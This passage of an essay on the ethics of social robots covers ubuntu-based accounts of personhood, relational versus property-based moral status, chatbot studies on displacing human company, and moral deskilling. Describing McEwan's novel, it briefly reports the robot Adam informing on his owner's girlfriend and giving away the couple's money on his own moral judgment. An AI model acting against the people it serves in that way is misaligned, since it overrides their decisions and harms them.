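Two months before Friedman's paper appeared, *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker and Atuire, with Martin Odei Ajei, 2022) used ubuntu to reach a very different conclusion, that a social robot could be a person with high moral status. Its example is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, a solar-powered "artificial friend" to a sick girl named Josie. Klara is loyal and kind, becomes part of the family and wins their affection. Jecker and Atuire conclude that, whether or not she is sentient, she is a person in the ubuntu sense because she can commune with others and shows social virtues.

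Jecker and Atuire contrast her with Adam, the robot in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*. Adam is sentient and brilliant at moral reasoning. He reports his owner's girlfriend for lying in court and gives away the money the couple depend on. While she is in prison, the couple lose the chance to adopt a boy they love. Adam would count as a person on a Kantian or utilitarian view, but not on Jecker and Atuire's, because he never becomes part of the human community around him. They don't consider him a mere object either.

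Jecker and Atuire agree with Friedman that people become persons, or fully human, through relationships. But they reject two assumptions in step 2, that the other party to a humane relation must be human and that it must really feel what it expresses. They cite an argument by Meacham and Studley that the carer's expressive behaviour makes care real, whatever the carer feels. They also note that in some African traditions people have duties to their ancestors, who are not sentient, for as long as the community keeps its ties to them.

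The two papers also use ubuntu to answer different questions. Friedman asks what happens to Chuck's character, and she holds that being less than fully human doesn't lower anyone's moral status. Jecker and Atuire ask whether Klara has moral status, which in their view does rise and fall with how well someone relates to others. They never ask whether Josie becomes a better person through Klara, though their account suggests that she could.

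Another essay from the same Oxford institute, *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, objects that Jecker assumes what she needs to prove, that an AI can really be kind or caring. The objection has force because a novelist can make Klara loyal, but the dispute is about whether an actual robot is loyal or only behaves loyally. The practical disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Jecker and Atuire say that today's robots are not like Klara, and they would save a human over a robot when other things are equal. They also accept that social robots can damage human social life, which they blame partly on companies that design robots for profit, and they want designers to aim for something more like Klara.

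### What a body adds

A robot can crowd out human relationships only if people become attached to it. In a 2022 chapter on sex and love robots, written with Nyholm and Frank, Friedman explains why a humanlike body makes attachment more likely. They compare Harmony with an imaginary purple, headless sex robot with tentacles, an idea they develop from Kate Devlin's work. The imaginary robot might give someone physical pleasure, but few people would want to have breakfast with it.

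A body can create a sense of intimacy even without conversation. The Dutch artist Hanneke Wetzer bought a sex doll, Nadiah, when she became lonely during the 2020 lockdown, and photographed the two of them on the sofa as if they were watching a film with a bag of crisps. A man who calls himself Davecat has considered himself married to a doll for more than twenty years. The chapter also mentions a woman who fell in love with the Berlin Wall, so a human shape isn't necessary. Such cases are rarer and stranger, though.

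The body also raises expectations that the robot can't meet. In one scene, Chuck tells Harmony that he was sexually abused as a child, and the robot cannot respond as a human partner would. Catrin Misselhorn thinks that by confiding in it, he treats himself as a thing that needs no recognition from another mind. A reviewer of the film was more positive, writing that Harmony seemed to help him develop intimacy and trust. The chapter includes both readings, along with Janina Loh's view that people should value the ability to form such attachments as part of human diversity.

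It also mentions in a footnote that the story ends with Chuck discovering that the relationship is not for him, which the ubuntu paper leaves out. One man's change of mind proves little, but it shows that a robot can replace a partner temporarily, and that Friedman's main example of crowding out may be closer to McArthur's idea of a robot as a step back towards people.

### Testing for crowding out

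Friedman doesn't try to answer the empirical question of whether robots usually displace human relationships. The closest research is on chatbots. They lack a body, which is the feature she thinks makes attachment most likely, but like robots, they can take up time that people would otherwise spend with each other.

Two randomised studies from 2025 were designed to examine this. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology jointly ran one of them and described it in two papers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) lists four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and paid each participant $100. They compared an engaging voice with a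 neutral voice and with text, and personal conversations with non-personal and open-ended ones.

Socialising is the outcome closest to crowding out. Loneliness is a poor proxy for it, because a chatbot that makes someone less lonely may also give them less reason to ring a friend. Friedman's fear is therefore compatible with the earlier research, cited in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, in which chatbots reduced loneliness. However, the paper's own comparisons are between groups of chatbot users, so they can show which kinds of use draw people away from others, but not how much company the participants would have had without a chatbot.

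*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned participants to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play games over three weeks. The researchers expected people who longed more for social connection to anthropomorphise the chatbot more, and those who did so to see larger effects on their human relationships. This is very close to the mechanism Friedman describes. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to anthropomorphise the chatbot, so a link between anthropomorphism and social effects might only reflect existing differences between participants.

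Three weeks is also short for a process that might take years, and counting social contacts doesn't measure whether those contacts were humane in Ramose's sense. To test Friedman's claim about humanoids, researchers would have to place robots in people's homes for much longer, include a comparison group without robots, and record how often participants saw other people and how they treated them.

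## Whether relationships give robots moral status, and what robots change in us

Friedman's arguments about cruelty and crowding out both concern how robots affect people. They leave open whether a robot that has shared an old woman's home for ten years is itself owed moral consideration. Defenders of the relational approach think it might be. Friedman is mostly closer to their opponents on this question, even though she writes so much about relationships.

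### The case for relations

Mark Coeckelbergh and the American philosopher David Gunkel have defended the relational approach for more than a decade. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) summarize the view they oppose as an argument: a certain property, such as sentience, is enough for moral status; this being has that property; so it has moral status. They question both premises, because philosophers disagree about which property counts and nobody can look inside a machine to confirm that it has the property. They also ask what entitles humans to set the test for everything else, given that people have used rationality and consciousness as grounds for treating other humans as subhuman.

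According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, people respond to something first and only afterwards credit it with the inner properties that would justify their response. The child in the hotel lobby begs the man to stop kicking the robot before she has formed any opinion about robot consciousness. If someone asked her why, she might say that he was hurting it. For Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, that answer is a product of her response rather than the reason for it. Moral status then depends on a being's relationship to people and how they decide to respond to it.

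Gunkel starts from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics begins when we encounter another, before we know what the other is. Gunkel extends this "other" to animals and machines. Coeckelbergh focuses more on what shapes the encounter beforehand, such as language, technology and existing social relations. Industrial farming, for example, treats pigs as raw material, which largely settles their moral standing before anyone meets a particular pig. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) uses this idea to explain why people can reason that a robot is just a machine and still experience it as something more.

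The relational approach can also explain why many people think they owe something to rivers and forests, which have no consciousness as far as anyone can tell. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, offer a practical reason for the approach. Millions of people have formed lasting emotional bonds with conversational AI, but no regulation distinguishes these bonds from the ordinary use of a tool, and nobody can verify whether the systems are sentient. This is a good reason to regulate the bonds, but a regulator could protect users without taking a view on the AI's status.

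### The case for properties

*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) raises five objections to the relational approach: it makes moral status depend on human recognition, neglects what the entity itself is like, is biased towards humans, leaves out AI that is not social, and invites exploitation.

Two imaginary machines show why these objections have force. Suppose engineers build a conscious system to run a warehouse. It has no face or voice, and nobody thinks of it as company. If moral status comes from relationships, the system seems to have none, however much it suffers. Now suppose a toy company builds a robot with no inner life, and children adore it. On the same view, the company has given its product moral status by making it charming, and it can use that status to sell upgrades.

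The chapter recommends rationality, intelligence, autonomy and self-awareness as criteria that apply to any species. But a newborn baby does badly on these criteria, and anyone who judges intelligence by performance would have to grant that today's AI systems partly meet them. A defender of the properties-based approach would do better to start from the ability to suffer, which includes newborns and explains what is wrong in the warehouse.

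Critics also commonly charge the relational approach with relativism. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, finds the relational case for robot rights unmotivated and its consequences highly problematic. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that moral status, once a community has established it, is a social fact that no individual can change at will. This answers the worry that each person could decide moral status for themselves, but a whole community can still be wrong. Slave-owning societies, for example, had stable, shared practices about who had moral status. To condemn such exclusions, as they want to, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh need to explain what those societies owed the people they excluded before anyone recognised the obligation.

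Critics also suspect that the relational approach still relies on properties. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that it is the properties-based approach in disguise, because how people relate to a thing depends on what it is like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that properties matter only as they appear to people within a relationship, and that the properties-based approach is the one in disguise.

Nyholm's version of the objection is harder to answer. He grants that Gunkel is probably right about the order in which people form their judgements, but denies that this makes mental properties unimportant to how people ought to treat others. Similarly, a doctor may decide at a glance that a man has pneumonia and X-ray him afterwards, but whether he has it doesn't depend on which came first.

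Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would say that the comparison fails, because an X-ray can show a diseased lung but nothing can show what another being is in itself. But a fact can matter even when nobody has access to it. Suppose a patient is paralysed but awake and in agony during surgery, and the surgeons treat her as unconscious because she looks unconscious. Her agony makes the situation terrible even though they can't detect it.

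### Relations as a basis for human status

Some philosophers have proposed that humans, too, get their moral status from relationships. On this view, people matter morally because of the practices through which they come to respect and value one another, rather than because of a trait they all share. One attraction is that no machine could undermine human status by acquiring such a trait.

Adrienne de Ruiter argues in *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) that social AI poses a problem for both this view and accounts based on traits. People often make mistakes in how they relate morally to others, and social AI makes these mistakes more likely because designers deliberately give it the traits and forms of interaction that people respond to morally in humans and animals. If the appearance of a moral relationship can mislead, people need some further basis for telling which relationships properly confer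 status.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could object that the word "mistakes" requires a standard outside the relationship, which they reject. But they criticise industrial farming for excluding animals from moral consideration, so they also think that people can relate to others wrongly, and they too need de Ruiter's further ground.

One possible criterion for moral status is how irreplaceable a robot is in its social network, which Wang proposes in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*. This would exclude a toy that children swap for next year's model. But it would also seem to include a widow's wedding ring, which is irreplaceable even though it can't be wronged.

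### Where Friedman stands

The chapter *Social Robots and Society*, which Friedman co-wrote with Nyholm as lead author, sorts views about robots as moral patients into four classes. According to a note on contributions in the book (edited by van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023), Nyholm wrote the first draft of this part. Friedman added to it and wrote the first draft of the part on social effects.

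Applied to the robot in the lobby, the four classes ask different things:

- Can it *have* morally relevant properties? Thomas Metzinger, among others, thinks people could build conscious robots, which would then deserve moral consideration. Few think current robots qualify.
- Can it *imitate* them? Danaher argues that a robot deserves consideration if it consistently behaves like a being with moral status, whatever happens inside it. Carissa Véliz calls such machines "moral zombies" and denies that they can be patients.
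- Can it *symbolise* them? For Sparrow, kicking a robot is not morally neutral, because of what the act represents.
- Do people *relate* to it as a member of the moral community? Coeckelbergh and Gunkel ask this, and so does Christopher Wareham, who uses ubuntu to argue that robots could become persons through other persons, just as humans do.

Friedman judges robots by their properties when she says that current robots feel nothing and so are not "real" moral patients. In her 2025 article she also reports the view that a robot's behaviour matters more than what goes on inside it. She adds that, on this view, people could consider the robot at least a *perceived* moral patient.

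Friedman differs from Gunkel and Coeckelbergh in distinguishing real moral patients from perceived ones. In their view, nobody can step outside all relationships to check whether a perceived patient is also a real one, so nobody can know that a robot is "only a perceived moral patient".

Properties also matter in Friedman's use of ubuntu, since a robot cannot take full part in humane relations, largely because it feels nothing. Wareham draws on the same tradition but holds that a community can make a robot a person by welcoming it. Friedman therefore has a relational theory of how human beings become moral and something close to a properties-based view of which beings people can wrong. The evidence does not support a stronger description of her view, because she limits her claim to current robots and never defends feeling as the right criterion.

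She may also favour combining properties and relations. In 2025 her text with Nyholm on doing so was forthcoming in *Relational Ethics*, a collection edited by Gunkel and Abootaleb Safdari. Showler (2024), in *The Moral Status of Social Robots*, also tries to reconcile the two positions, on pragmatic grounds. In the simplest combination, a being's properties would determine whether it can be wronged, and its relationships would determine what a particular person owes it. For example, a daughter owes her father visits that she doesn't owe his elderly neighbours, although they all have the same moral status.

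Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that how people should interact with an AI system depends on its social role as well as its properties. Friedman, Nyholm and Coeckelbergh are among the paper's more than sixty authors. Suppose a lonely user confides in a chatbot, which replies that it cannot discuss personal matters. This would be a reasonable boundary for a mathematics tutor but a serious failure for an app that screens people for mental illness. The role changes what the user can expect without giving the chatbot any moral status, which is probably why philosophers who disagree about moral status could co-author the paper.

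### From classifying robots to what they change

In *Towards a social-relational approach*, an early statement of his view, Coeckelbergh also claims that people who live with intelligent robots do not remain the same humans as before. One can accept this without accepting his theory of moral status. Friedman develops a similar idea in *Artefacts of Change*.

Friedman starts from her research programme's idea of conceptual disruption. *Social Robots and Society* describes two forms of it. Either no existing concept fits a thing, or two conflicting concepts fit about equally well and people have to choose. When Sony announced in 2014 that it would stop supporting older models of its robot dog AIBO, some owners took this to mean that their dogs would die, and held funerals for them. The dogs seemed more than "broken" but not quite "dead".

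Friedman thinks philosophers have focused so much on classifying robots that they have neglected how robots change people's experience of everything else. She borrows her alternative from post-phenomenology, which treats technologies as more than instruments because they mediate how people experience and relate to the world. Someone who wears glasses sees the world through them, and someone who wears a watch experiences the day partly as a series of hours. A humanoid robot differs from both because people relate to the robot itself. Friedman expects this to change how people relate to technology, to other people and to themselves.

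### From tool to possible end in itself

People traditionally see machines as tools. Friedman quotes J. Storrs Hall's remark that "we have never considered ourselves to have moral duties to our machines".

People feel inclined to treat humanoid robots well for the robots' own sake. Friedman argues that this inclination raises the possibility that a technology could be an end in itself, not just a means to human ends. If legislators began to regulate how owners treat humanoids, people might come to see other technologies differently too.

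So far, though, only how people regard some machines has changed. Whether any machine *is* an end in itself remains the old question about moral status, which the article set out to go beyond. The AIBO funerals also suggest that a technology doesn't need a human shape to change how people regard it.

### Losing practice in patience

Crowding out, as Friedman described it in 2022, reduces how much people see of one another. In 2025 she added that robots could also make people worse at the relationships they still have. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls it *moral deskilling*. Vallor argues that people learn moral skills the way they learn shoemaking or gardening, by practising repeatedly under the right conditions. If a technology removes the practice, the skill may decline.

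Friedman gives the example of patience, which people learn by putting up with one another's faults. A manufacturer can programme a robot partner to meet its owner's every need, and the sex robot Roxxxy already came with a choice of "personality" settings. Someone who lives with such a robot has few occasions to be patient and may later be less tolerant of a human partner who is tired or forgetful.

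The prediction assumes that the robot's owner doesn't get enough practice elsewhere, but most people also have colleagues, neighbours and relatives who can be trying. The risk is probably greatest for someone who has not yet learned patience, such as a teenager whose first romantic partner is a machine. The risk also depends on design, because a manufacturer could build a robot that sometimes refuses. Deskilling should get worse as robots improve, because a robot that keeps misunderstanding its owner requires a lot of patience.

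Friedman also discusses Dylan Evans's objection to perfect partners, which makes her worry less pressing. Evans argues that a robot that could never leave would be unsatisfying, because people want a partner who is free to go and chooses to stay. If he is right, many people will tire of their compliant robots before they forget how to live with other people. There are exceptions, such as Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who married a holographic character in 2018.

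In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly declared that the company's language model LaMDA was a sentient person. The chapter *Social Robots and Society* suggests that such technologies can also make people less skilled at telling sentient beings from machines. This would make de Ruiter's problem worse, since people would be less able to judge which of their relationships are what they seem.

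### A different picture of ourselves

The third change returns to the question of human uniqueness in Utrecht's original vacancy. Friedman expects two reactions.

One response is to look for a new feature that sets humans apart. Aristotle held that humans are political animals, but Saudi Arabia has made the robot Sophia an honorary citizen, and Sophia has appeared at a United Nations meeting. Most people don't conclude that Sophia is human, so they look for a different distinguishing feature, perhaps morality. Friedman thinks that machines able to make moral decisions could call that feature into question too.

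The other reaction is to think of humans as more like machines. Hiroshi Ishiguro and Sophia's maker, David Hanson, say they build humanoids partly to learn what makes people human. Sætra warns of "robotomorphy", in which people apply what they learn from robots to themselves. Friedman compares this to scientists applying findings from rats to humans, which critics thought had warped the understanding of human nature.

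The search for uniqueness separates humans from machines, while the mechanical picture likens humans to them, but both reactions could occur in different people or even in the same person. The Sophia example is weak evidence for either. Critics have long complained that Sophia's makers present it as far more intelligent than it is, so its citizenship reflects publicity more than politics. Language models challenge human uniqueness more seriously because they converse and reason without a body. A humanoid might add the shock of seeing those abilities in a machine with a human face.

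Friedman also doesn't say how a changed self-image would affect human moral status, although her 4TU project profile, *Cindy Friedman*, specifically mentions moral status. Seeing humans as mechanical need not lower that status. If moral status depends on the ability to suffer, people would keep it even if they turned out to be a kind of machine, because they could still suffer.

### Prediction and evidence

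*Artefacts of Change* anticipates effects but does not measure them. Most of its claims are about what robots "may" or "could" do, and several are questions. Friedman takes her reason for acting early from David Collingridge, but the other half of his dilemma is that nobody knows much about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. Early warnings are therefore useful mainly as hypotheses for researchers to test.

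Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, call for research into how people's cooperative expectations change when AI takes over social roles. Researchers in such a programme could test the claim about patience by giving some participants a companion that always complies and others one that sometimes refuses, then comparing how the two groups treat their human partners some months later.

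Friedman leaves open whether the changes would be good. She quotes Darling's view that people who feel for their robots are showing an instinct to be kind, which is not a vice. Even the mechanical picture might have benefits, for instance if it made people less inclined to blame someone for being depressed. She writes that a full assessment is beyond the scope of the article. That is reasonable for a short paper, but it leaves readers with a list of things to watch for and little help in deciding whether to build the robots.

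Friedman supports her premise that humanoids are still rudimentary with works from 2020 and 2022, one of them about Tesla's robot. The premise was already out of date when the article appeared, at least for conversation. A month earlier, Earp, Friedman and colleagues had described AI's ability to play social roles as unprecedented in a nonhuman entity, and language models have improved a great deal since.

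Friedman claims that nobody would mistake today's humanoids for people, and a robot that walks well or works a factory shift doesn't refute this. Tesla's robot has a human outline but isn't designed to have a human face, so by her own definition it is closer to Pepper than to Sophia. This part of her premise would hold even if such machines were widely used. But several of the changes she predicts don't depend on a convincing body. Someone whose perfect partner is a phone app can become less patient, and millions of people are already attached to conversational AI, so society is no longer at the early stage she was writing for.
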